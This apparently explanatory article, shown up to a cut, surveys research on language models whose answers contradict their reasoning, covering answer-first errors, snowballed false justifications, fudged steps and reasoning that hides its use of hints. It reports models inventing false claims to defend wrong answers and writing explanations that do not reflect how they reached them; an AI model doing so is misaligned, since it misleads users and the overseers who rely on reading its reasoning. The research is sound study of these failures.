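# When a language model's answer contradicts its own reasoning: causes and training remedies

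## What a mismatch between reasoning and answer is

Language models often give reasoning to support their answers. The reasoning and the answer usually agree, but occasionally the reasoning, read on its own, leads to a different answer from the one the model gives.

*Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026) describes how several chatbots answered the question "Is 2027 next year?" in January 2026. The free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, then running model 5.2, said no, then apologized, noted that the current year was 2026, and ended the same reply with yes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with "No, 2027 is not next year", gave the date as January 15, 2026, and continued "so next year would be 2027" before retracting its initial answer. Its explanation was sound but supported the opposite of that answer.

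### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so each token can depend only on the text before it. In ordinary use the model can't delete what it has written, so "No" stays and becomes part of the input for every later token. The model can only correct itself by writing more text, which is why Claude's reply has a "wait" in the middle, where a person typing would have gone back and changed the first word.

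A model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, is the step-by-step text it writes in support of an answer. This text may follow the answer (answer-first), as in the 2027 replies, or precede it (reasoning-first). Users once had to ask for it with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, produce it without being asked. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as producing output in two stages, first a long stretch of thinking, with second thoughts and abandoned attempts, and then a reply with the final answer and perhaps a short explanation. The thinking is often hidden, and several companies show users only a summary.

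Much of these models' training is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a problem, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of response that score highly more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the scoring rule does not check the reasoning.

### Defining and counting mismatches

Take a question *q*, written reasoning *r* and a stated answer *a*. Let *I*(*q*, *r*) be the implied answer, meaning the answer a reader would take from the reasoning if someone had covered up the stated one. The response is a mismatch when

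*I*(*q*, *r*) ≠ *a*.

This definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so an evaluator can look for mismatches without an answer key. The evaluator must still decide which statement counts as *a*. In Claude's 2027 reply, the implied answer is yes but the opening answer is no, which is a mismatch. A scorer who reads only the last line would see yes and record no mismatch.

Reasoning models raise the same difficulty about *r* because they may write two pieces of reasoning, one in the thinking and one in the visible reply. In one example, Xiong and colleagues edited the end of the thinking so that it settled on option B, 39 percent, for a survey question about Tunisia. The visible reply then explained why 39 percent was too high and gave option A, 24 percent. That answer is a mismatch with the thinking but is consistent with the visible explanation.

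A person or a model also has to judge which answer the reasoning implies. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each response and asked a judge to pick the option that the remaining reasoning supported, or to mark it "inconclusive". The responses came from six models answering multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and government, in six languages. Two human annotators chose the same option 80 percent of the time. The language model that judged the full set of about 65,000 responses agreed with the human consensus on 15 of 24 test cases. Those cases were probably harder than average, but disagreement on 9 of 24 is still high compared with the mismatch rates the study reports for English, which range from 0.9 to 3.1 percent. Comparisons between models scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

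A mismatch is harder to identify when the thinking is long. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) examined the thinking of two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, on a benchmark of Italian proverbs. It found that both models kept mentioning all the possible answers throughout and decided only in the last few lines, while still considering the alternatives. It also found responses that did not fit the thinking before them.

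The inconsistency rate is the number of mismatched responses divided by the number of valid responses, which are those whose reasoning and answer the evaluator can separate and judge. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses this formula. Studies differ in what they include in the numerator. *CORA* counts a response as inconsistent if its reasoning contradicts the answer or contains no conclusion. Ovalle and colleagues likewise treat "inconclusive" reasoning as failing to support the answer. Xiong and colleagues rarely have this problem because they write a conclusion into the reasoning themselves. The denominator also varies. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides by the total number of items in the test set.

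Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 960 are valid. In 48 of the valid responses, the reasoning implies a different answer from the one given, and in another 24 it implies no answer. The inconsistency rate among valid responses is 5.0 percent if only contradictions count and 7.5 percent if missing conclusions also count. Dividing the 48 contradictions by all 1,000 responses instead gives 4.8 percent.

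The choice can matter far more than that with real models. One small model in the study by Cao and colleagues got 51 percent of a set of visual puzzles right but had an inconsistency rate of 100 percent. It is unlikely that every one of those responses argued for a different answer. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or vacuous reasoning, which their rule counts as inconsistent. For a larger model on a mathematics benchmark, they report a rate of 15.8 percent in their main results, but their breakdown of responses by type puts 60.7 percent in the inconsistent categories. Treating unfinished responses differently in the two calculations would produce such a gap. Whatever the cause, comparing inconsistency rates across studies requires checking what each study counted.

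### Right and wrong reasoning, right and wrong answers

Reasoning and answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In the table below, reasoning counts as right if the answer it implies is correct. The question is always 17 + 25, and the correct answer is 42.

| Reasoning | Answer | Example | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | "7 + 5 = 12, carry the 1; 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which makes 42." Answer: 42 | No |
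| Right | Wrong | "7 + 5 = 12, carry the 1; 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which makes 42." Answer: 32 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | "7 + 5 = 12; 1 + 2 = 3, which makes 32." Answer: 42 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | "7 + 5 = 12; 1 + 2 = 3, which makes 32." Answer: 32 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | "7 + 5 = 12; 1 + 2 = 3, which makes 32." Answer: 52 | Yes |

Wrong reasoning with a wrong answer takes up two rows because the two errors may or may not be the same error.

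Real models have produced all of these combinations. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 multiplied 858 by 624. It worked out the three partial products correctly, as 3,432, 17,160 and 514,800, but gave their sum as 533,392 instead of 535,392. In another example, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo added 625,126 and 542,611. Its column-by-column steps put a 6 in the millions place and an 8 in the next, but it gave the total as 1,163,737. The correct total is 1,167,737, so the steps and the answer were wrong in different ways.

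That addition is a mismatch by the definition above, but Bao and colleagues do not count it as one, because their "consistency error" covers only right reasoning with a wrong answer and wrong reasoning with a right answer. They also hold the reasoning to a stricter standard than the one used in the table. In a logic puzzle, GPT-4 skipped a premise it needed but still reached the correct conclusion and gave it as its answer. Bao and colleagues class this as wrong reasoning with a right answer, although the reasoning and the answer agree. Their error rates therefore count some of the same cases as inconsistency rates but cannot replace them.

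One kind of mismatch is often much more common than the other, but which kind varies by model and task. On six-digit addition, GPT-3.5-Turbo combined wrong steps with a right answer in 64.8 percent of cases and never combined right steps with a wrong answer. On three-digit multiplication, it combined right steps with a wrong answer in 44.0 percent of cases and did the reverse in 0.4 percent. These are models from 2023, and current ones would not make such arithmetic errors, but the imbalance appears in other models too. Huang and colleagues tested Video-R1-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, and found right reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4 percent of responses, against 2.5 percent for wrong reasoning with a right answer. In the image models that Cao and colleagues tested, the answer was more often correct than the reasoning when the two disagreed. It is therefore a mistake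 to assume that the reasoning is correct whenever there is a mismatch.

### Agreement, correctness and faithfulness

Agreement means that the stated answer matches the written reasoning, and correctness means that the answer matches the facts. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, which happens inside the model and cannot be seen by reading the text. A response can have any one of these properties and lack another.

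A model's reasoning can agree with its answer even when both are wrong. Landymore asked Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, whether 2027 was next year. It said no, because 2027 was two years away from 2026 and next year was 2028. The reasoning is absurd, but it supports the answer. Consistent but wrong responses are common on harder material. In the visual puzzle results that Cao and colleagues break down by type, 21 percent of one model's responses were consistent and wrong, compared with 12.9 percent that were inconsistent and right.

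Mismatches are more common when the final answer is wrong. For wrong answers, the English inconsistency rates in the study by Ovalle and colleagues rose to between 3.4 and 12.9 percent. But the models answered 87 to 89 percent of the English questions correctly, and the figures imply that roughly half of each model's mismatches accompanied a correct answer. A mismatch can even help. Xiong and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning may reach the right result midway and then end on a wrong one, in which case an answer that doesn't follow the ending is better.

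A small sum is the clearest case of reasoning that agrees with a correct answer but is unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers traced two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out its last digit, which together produced 95. When Claude was asked how it got there, its output described the method taught in school, in which one carries the 1. That explanation implies the stated answer, which is correct, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

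Looking inside a model in this way is slow, so researchers often test faithfulness from outside. In an experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, Anthropic put a hint about the answer into a question and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned using it. If a model uses the hint without mentioning it and writes an argument for the hinted option, its reasoning is unfaithful even though it matches the answer. This kind of failure may well be more common than a mismatch. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, in the unfaithful reasoning it examined, models more often kept writing plausible steps after settling on an answer than openly contradicted themselves. An inconsistency rate of zero would therefore be weak evidence of faithfulness.

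When a model's reasoning leads to one answer and the model gives another, the written reasoning did not determine the answer. Anyone can see this mismatch from the response alone. It matters to people who oversee AI systems because developers hope to catch mistakes and misconduct by reading a model's reasoning, which works only if the reasoning has a real connection to what the model goes on to do. It also matters to ordinary readers, who will probably trust the answer if they check the steps and find them sound.

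A mismatch shows only that the reasoning did not determine the answer, and the reasoning may still have influenced it. GPT-4's wrong product of 858 and 624 differs from the right one in a single digit, which would be unlikely if the partial products had played no part. Bao and colleagues tested this kind of influence directly by replacing numbers in GPT-3.5-Turbo's multiplication steps with random digits, and its accuracy fell from 45.4 percent to zero. The answers therefore depended heavily on the steps, even though correct steps were often followed by a wrong total on the same task.

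## When the answer comes first and the explanation contradicts it

A language model often answers a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No" first and explains afterwards. This is the clearest case of early commitment, in which a model settles on an answer, in its text or internal state, before it writes the reasoning. The opening word stays in the text, and if it is wrong, the model can defend it, distort its reasoning to fit it, contradict it or retract it.

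### Four ways to continue from a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It answered no and defended the answer by claiming that 9677 is 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. The false multiplication supports the model's answer, so the explanation does not contradict it.

An explanation can get the facts right and then draw a wrong conclusion that fits the answer already given. *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive December*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects replies from ChatGPT, mostly from GPT-4. One question was whether two statements were both false: that Lego is generally fun to play with, and that 143 is a composite (non-prime) number. ChatGPT answered yes, then correctly factored 143 into 11 × 13, which makes the second statement true, but concluded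 "So, this is false." Evaluators could disagree about whether the explanation contradicts the answer, because the factorization implies "no" but the stated conclusion supports "yes".

Asked a similar question, about whether the earth revolves around the sun and whether chameleons are mammals, ChatGPT again opened by calling both statements false. In its explanation it called the statement about the earth true but never corrected the opening, which makes this a clear mismatch. Claude's reply about 2027 is a retraction, because it opened with no and then took that back.

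The essay attributes these replies partly to phrasing. ChatGPT tends to copy the wording of the question, and a reply that starts with "Both statements are" has few natural continuations other than "true" or "false". If so, the model can commit itself a few words before it gives the answer. The replies are one person's hand-picked examples, and GPT-5 answered nearly all the questions correctly.

### Snowballing

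Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether models defend wrong answers with claims that they can otherwise recognise as false. They called this hallucination snowballing, "hallucination" being the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had)
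- whether a traveler could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities (it was never possible)

To justify a wrong answer to any of these questions, the model has to make a specific false claim that is easy to check, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, began 98.4 percent of its replies with yes or no, and GPT-4 began 95.7 percent that way. GPT-3.5 was wrong 60 percent of the time and GPT-4 83 percent, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer. The researchers then put the false claims from these justifications back to the same model in a new conversation, with questions such as "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" GPT-3.5 recognised 67 percent of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. In the version of the paper published in 2024, a third model, LLaMA2-70B-chat,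 recognised 94 percent. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims, and the models probably made them to fit the answer they had already given.

The exact figures call for some caution because every question in a set has the same correct answer. A model that tends to call large odd numbers composite would fail almost the whole prime set, whatever its ability. The recognition test has the same weakness because none of the proposed factors divides a prime, so a model that tends to say no would appear to catch its errors. Results also vary widely around the averages. GPT-3.5 recognised 97 percent of its false flight claims but only 37 percent of its false factorizations.

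Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the average error rate to 9.4 percent for GPT-3.5 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4. Snowballing still occurred, because a false statement early in the reasoning can have the same effect as a false answer. In one response, GPT-3.5 wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then invented a third to complete the list. Choosing tokens more randomly didn't help. Snowballing also persisted under beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once and could in principle drop one that began badly.

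Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models whose first step is wrong usually end with a wrong answer, despite their reputation for correcting themselves. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the individual claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported too. In a larger model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the ratio was 1.71. Unsupported claims were still rarer in larger models. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported fell from 74 to 29 percent as size increased. The chance after an unsupported claim fell by a smaller proportion, which is why the ratio rose.

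### Why the opening answer is wrong

Snowballing begins with a wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues argue that for some questions a model is bound to give one if it answers immediately. These models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many operations at once, but when each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete before it produces a token. A model that answers in its first token has to work within that limit. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token brings another pass through the layers, and the model can use what it has already written.

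In the flight questions, the starting city has flights to two others, and each of those has flights to two more, where the routes end. To tell whether city I is reachable from city F, a model must find the flights out of F, then the flights out of those destinations, and check whether I is among the places reached. GPT-4 answered yes and gave the route F, H, K, G, B, I. But there is no flight from K to G, as GPT-4 confirmed when asked separately.

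The formal version of the argument relies on Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a transformer with limited numerical precision can, in a single step, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however large the input. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, finding routes in networks of any size is outside this class.

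But the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't prove that a particular model can't handle 12 flights. A large enough network could also store all the primes below 20,000. Nor does the argument explain the errors on the senator questions well. GPT-4 got 87 percent of them wrong, even though they mostly require recalling who attended which college.

Wrong answers also occur on questions that need almost no calculation. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave short factual questions to nine instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions). They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer. If the total was at least 20 percent and the model still answered incorrectly, they called the error a commitment failure. These failures made up 16 percent of errors in the smallest models,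 41 percent in the largest Qwen model and 47 percent in the largest Llama model.

The correct answer to one question was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin one of the cathedral's names had a combined probability of 50 percent, split mainly among "Saint" at 24 percent, "C" at 13 percent and "St" at 12 percent. "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, had 31 percent. The software picked the single most probable token, so it started the wrong answer even though the right one had more total probability. Such splits are rare in large instruction-tuned models, where a wrong token that gets picked is usually more probable than all the right ones combined. When Qwen models chose a wrong first token in this way, its average probability rose from 31 percent in the smallest model to 57 percent in the largest. It stayed near 30 percent at every size in models without instruction tuning,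 so the tuning seems to cause this increase.

The range of 16 to 47 percent probably overstates how often the models were close to the right answer. In about 80 percent of commitment failures, the first token was right and the answer went wrong afterwards, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" could come from any well-known Adam, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't tell which one. Commitment failures in which the first token was wrong made up only 2.9 to 10.2 percent of all errors.

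These results weaken limited computation as a general explanation of wrong opening answers, since recalling a name takes few sequential steps. They don't rule it out for the flight questions, which Yeom and colleagues did not test. Their measure would reveal little there anyway, because with only two possible answers, the less likely one can easily have a probability of 20 percent even if the model has worked nothing out. Step-by-step prompting reduced GPT-4's error rate on the flight questions from 88 to 4 percent, as we would expect if limited computation were the cause. But limited computation would explain only the wrong opening. The model's explanation then supports that opening because later tokens depend on earlier ones, whatever caused the initial error.

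### Changing the order

If answering first causes errors, reasoning first should prevent some of them. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, began with a mistake many models made at the time. They answered that 9.11 was greater than 9.9 and then generated a justification. Claude answered correctly when Xie asked only the question, but incorrectly when Xie told it to answer before reasoning.

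Xie then asked four models each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer before the reasoning and once with the reasoning before the answer. The questions came from four datasets: LogiQA (logical deduction), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (school and university subjects) and a BigBench task about humorous misspellings of film titles and musicians' names. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model gave the same answer both times.

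| Model | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 74.4 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 |

These figures compare answers from two separate responses, so they don't measure how often a response contradicts itself. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

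Reasoning first raised Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 76.4 to 82.1 percent, but three of the four models did slightly better on TruthfulQA when they answered first. When Claude answered first on a TruthfulQA question about when to watch out for vampires, it correctly said that vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it worked through vampire folklore and chose "at night". Claude did worse answering first when asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. It said no, then mentioned Wole Soyinka's 1986 prize for literature and argued that the prize belonged to Soyinka and not to the country. When it reasoned first, it counted Soyinka's prize and said yes.

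Xie also tried a two-pass method, called reflexive prompting, in which the model sees both of its responses and gives a final answer. The gains were small. Compared with the better of the two orders, the method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 83.4 to 84.5 percent for Claude and from 69.0 to 72.6 percent for Llama. A majority vote among three prompts did better for Llama, at 75.7 percent. On MMLU, Claude did slightly worse with the two-pass method than with reasoning first. In the second pass, the model mostly chose between its two earlier answers, and when both contained the same error, it nearly always repeated that error.

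The order matters much more for questions that require calculation. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, with LLaDA, a diffusion language model. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and first fills in the tokens it is most confident about, wherever they are, so it can settle the reasoning before the answer even if the answer comes first in the text. Answering first reduced Qwen's accuracy by up to 67 percent relative to reasoning first, and LLaDA's by no more than 14 percent. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen got about 23 percent right when it answered first, while LLaDA got about 55 percent right in either order.

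This is good evidence that the harm comes from computing the answer early rather than from where the answer appears in the text. LLaDA settled on its answer after about 10 of 256 steps on simple sums, but only after about 200 on the hardest arithmetic. However, *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that diffusion models can also settle on an answer before the reasoning is finished, and that making them wait improved accuracy in all three models tested.

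Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and the drop would probably be smaller in a model that can solve such problems without writing out the steps. For some tasks there may be no drop. In *PRISM-Bench* (2025), models were better at finding the first error in a solution when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. An explanation can also conflict with a correct answer. In one example from *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, gave the right answer after further training whether it answered or explained first, but its explanations still partly disagreed with that answer.

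### Reasoning written towards a fixed answer

Researchers can observe a model bending its reasoning to fit an answer by giving it a wrong answer and asking for reasoning that ends there. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* to create realistic student errors for testing tutoring software. They gave word problems with wrong answers to Claude Sonnet 4 and told it to write as a confident seventh grader who makes one plausible mistake. In some of its responses, the model solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer, which they call "correct-then-fudge".

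In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the answer supplied to Claude was 4. Claude set up the equation correctly, found 10, and then subtracted 6 to get 4, although there is no 6 in the problem. Another problem asked how many vacuum cleaners a saleswoman started with. The correct answer was 18, but the supplied answer was 36. Claude reached 18, declared it wrong and replaced it with "12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36", even though that calculation also equals 18.

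A second model graded 26,584 such pieces of reasoning for realism. It gave 23.8 percent the lowest score, which covers both correct-then-fudge reasoning and broken arithmetic or logic. It gave 67.3 percent the highest score, so Claude could usually invent a coherent mistake that led to the supplied answer. In a real answer-first reply, reasoning with such a mistake would agree with the wrong answer, and a check for mismatches would miss it.

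Ikram and colleagues also hid the end of each piece of reasoning and had a small model continue it, which roughly tests what answer the reasoning implies. The small model reached the supplied wrong answer in only 42.9 percent of cases. But it was imperfect at inferring answers, and had recovered only 70.2 percent of the wrong answers in a separate test on simulated student work. Claude was also following instructions, and its prompt contained both the correct and the wrong answer. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often models bend their reasoning unprompted.

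### How often models correct their own answers

A model has to depart from what it has already written to contradict or retract an opening answer, and models often fail to do so even when they can recognise the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it ended the reply there. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, models reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often on average when the error was in their own text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the reduction was 41.4 percent.

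Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3 percent of this gap on average, so most of the models could make the correction but rarely wrote a word that would start it. Tsui found that such words are almost absent from ordinary instruction-tuning data, while a typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens.

Tsui planted these errors, and the models had more trouble catching their own. When Tsui attributed the models' own uncorrected errors to a user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. That is far below the 67 to 94 percent in the snowballing study, probably because Zhang and colleagues isolated one easily checked claim at a time. Estimates of how many errors a model could have corrected depend heavily on how researchers ask.

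Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models retract wrong answers. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the details separately. They then let the model continue writing after its answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5 and 26 percent of these answers, depending on the model and the set of questions.

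More capable models may abandon a wrong start more often. Ikram and colleagues asked several models to continue flawed student work and explicitly told them not to correct it. Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the correct answer in 70.4 percent of cases, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 34.4 percent. If the same is true after a wrong opening word, better models will justify that word less often and contradict or retract it more often. Mismatches could then become a larger share of answer-first errors even as those errors become rarer. The 2027 replies fit this pattern, since the models worked out the right year immediately after giving the wrong answer. Reasoning models can avoid the problem by thinking before they write the visible reply, as long as the reply follows from the thinking.

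## When sound reasoning is followed by a different answer

Writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the answer agrees with it. The model predicts the answer as it does all other text, and no separate step copies the conclusion from the reasoning into the answer.

Besides the question *q* and the reasoning *r*, the text before the answer can include instructions, earlier replies and the user's objections. If *c* stands for all this other text, the model gives each possible answer *a* a probability

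*P*(*a* | *q*, *c*, *r*),

and the software picks an answer according to these probabilities. The implied answer *I*(*q*, *r*) normally has the highest probability, but another answer can overtake it. The user may have suggested a different one, for example, or reinforcement learning may have favored a wrong answer so strongly that the model keeps writing it after its reasoning has rejected it.

A mismatch can also happen by chance. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so if the answer implied by the reasoning has a probability of 97 percent, the model will give a different one about 3 times in 100. Researchers can largely rule this out by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

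### Correct steps and a wrong answer

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models logic problems in which a program could check every step. Their Novel Operator Test uses operators that combine two true-or-false values into one. Some are standard, such as AND and OR, and others have invented names, such as BLIF, which gives true only when the first value is true and the second is false. The prompt defines the operator in a table and asks for the value of an expression such as (A BLIF B) BLIF C. If A is true, B is false and C is true, the first operation gives true, and true BLIF true gives false. A problem's depth is its number of operations, from 1 to 10, and the test has 50 problems for each of nine operators at each depth.

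Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of the 450 problems at depth 7 wrong. In all 31, its steps were correct and ended in true, but it answered false. The temperature was zero, so random sampling is an unlikely cause. The replies didn't run out of space either, since they averaged about 348 tokens and the limit was 4,096. A tight limit can produce errors that look similar. When Rao and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy on one operator at depth 5 was 44 percent instead of 100, because its replies were cut off.

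The correct answer was true in all 31 errors, although it was false in about half of the problems. Slips in copying the result would have gone both ways, so Claude seems to have had a bias towards answering false that sometimes overrode its reasoning. The operator's name also mattered. XOR, which gives true when exactly one of its two values is true, produced no errors at depth 7, while ZENT, which is XOR under an invented name, produced 10 in 50 problems. Rao and colleagues conclude from their results at depth 5 that the name alone makes no significant difference, but that doesn't hold for Claude at depth 7. The errors don't require an unfamiliar name, though, because the standard operator IF-THEN produced 8 of them.

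To check that the steps made the right answer clear, the researchers showed each of the 31 pieces of reasoning to Claude in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude answered correctly all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times. This task was easier than the original problem because the question pointed to the last step, but the results show that the reasoning was not ambiguous.

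A different prompt removed the errors. It had instructions to look up each operation in the table, write down the result and carry it to the next step, and it had a space for the final answer at the end. On another 300 problems at depth 7, Claude made 34 errors with the standard prompt, again always answering false when the correct answer was true, and none with the table-lookup prompt. Its steps were already correct under the standard prompt, so the improvement must come from how the model gets from the last step to the answer. The lookup prompt makes the last result explicit and sets where the answer goes, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

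How we classify these errors depends on whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. Rao and colleagues describe Claude as reaching true and then declaring false, which puts the answer last. But their standard prompt asked for only "True" or "False", and a model might respond by giving that word first and working through the steps afterwards. That would be an answer-first mismatch, like the replies about 2027. Claude can't usually have answered first, because it got every XOR problem at depth 7 right, while GPT-4o, answering in a single token without any steps, got only 62 percent right at depth 2. But some of the 31 errors could still have begun with the answer, and in those cases the lookup prompt may have helped simply by moving the answer to the end.

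The effect is also narrow. GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, made no errors at depth 7. Claude's accuracy figures imply 14 errors at depth 6, 31 at depth 7 and 5 at depth 8. Rao and colleagues suggest that the chain first becomes too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably at depth 7, and that Claude may answer more cautiously on longer chains. That is a guess. Since the failure nearly disappears on the harder problems at depth 8, it could equally depend on some detail of wording. The pattern extends from chains that repeat one operator to chains that mix them, where 17 of Claude's 19 errors had correct steps.

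The errors did not always recur on the same problems. When the researchers reran Claude on the 31 problems at temperature zero, it made the same kind of error only 46 percent of the time, although the overall rate of such errors stayed close to 6 percent at all three temperatures they tried. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, and small differences between runs were apparently enough to change the answer.

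Rao and colleagues call the reasoning in these cases both correct and faithful, but reasoning that leads to "true" doesn't explain why the model answered "false."

### A wrong statement at the end of the reasoning

Those problems gave Claude no competing answer apart from the two words in the instructions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) supplied one by taking worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, keeping the correct steps, and changing the last line, "The answer is X", to give a wrong number. The model then received the question with the altered solution and had to state the answer. The table shows results in percent. The number in each model's name or in brackets is its size in billions of parameters.

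| Model | Correct with the original solution | Correct with the wrong last line | Gave the wrong number from the last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 |

Most of the smaller models followed the last line, while the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 1 of 100 cases. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Garcia used a more forceful wrong line for some models. With the plainer wording, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong number 59 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version and 1 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. The 100 percent figure also includes answers with a stray minus sign, such as −260 for 260, which the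 model often wrote. Counting only exact matches, it followed the wrong line in 30 percent of cases. None of its answers was correct by either count.

Qwen 2.5-7B was able to use the steps. When Garcia removed the last line, it got 99 percent of the problems right, again ignoring minus signs, compared with zero when the last line was false. When Garcia spoiled the steps but left a correct last line, Qwen 2.5-3B still answered 95 percent of problems correctly and Qwen3-8B 99 percent. These models were mostly copying the stated result.

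Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in 59 percent of cases when it was the last line, but in only 2 percent when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. The same model without instruction tuning followed the wrong last line even more often, in 90 percent of cases, so instruction tuning isn't the source of this behavior. Training on reasoning doesn't necessarily remove it, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 followed the wrong line 98 percent of the time.

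Size seems to matter more, although the two other 14-billion-parameter models, at 30 and 48 percent, were misled far more often than Qwen 2.5-14B. The largest model must have been using the steps, because it got only 30 percent of the problems right from the question alone, and among the 70 it couldn't solve that way, it followed the wrong line only once.

These cases differ from the usual mismatch. A reader who trusts the last line would take the wrong number as the solution's conclusion, so a model that repeats it agrees with that conclusion while contradicting the steps. Most of the models were also reading a finished solution that someone else had altered. Garcia partly addressed this by having Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions, keeping the 147 that were correct, and attaching a wrong last line to each. The model followed that line 69 percent of the time, about as often as with other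 people's solutions. But it was still reading text from its input, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a model writes a false last line unprompted.

In ordinary replies, reasoning usually ends by stating its result, so copying that result probably helps the answer agree with the reasoning. But a small model that misstates the result may repeat the error in its answer, even if the steps were sound. A larger model that uses both the steps and the stated result should be more reliable, particularly when the two agree, but it can still give a different answer after a user objects.

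### When the user objects

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested whether models stick to correct answers under pressure. The model answered a question in the first of nine rounds, and in each of the other eight the user objected and asked the question again. The objections included "Are you sure?", "Most people disagree with this" and a claim to be an expert, and two proposed a wrong answer. Their order varied between questions, and none contained new evidence.

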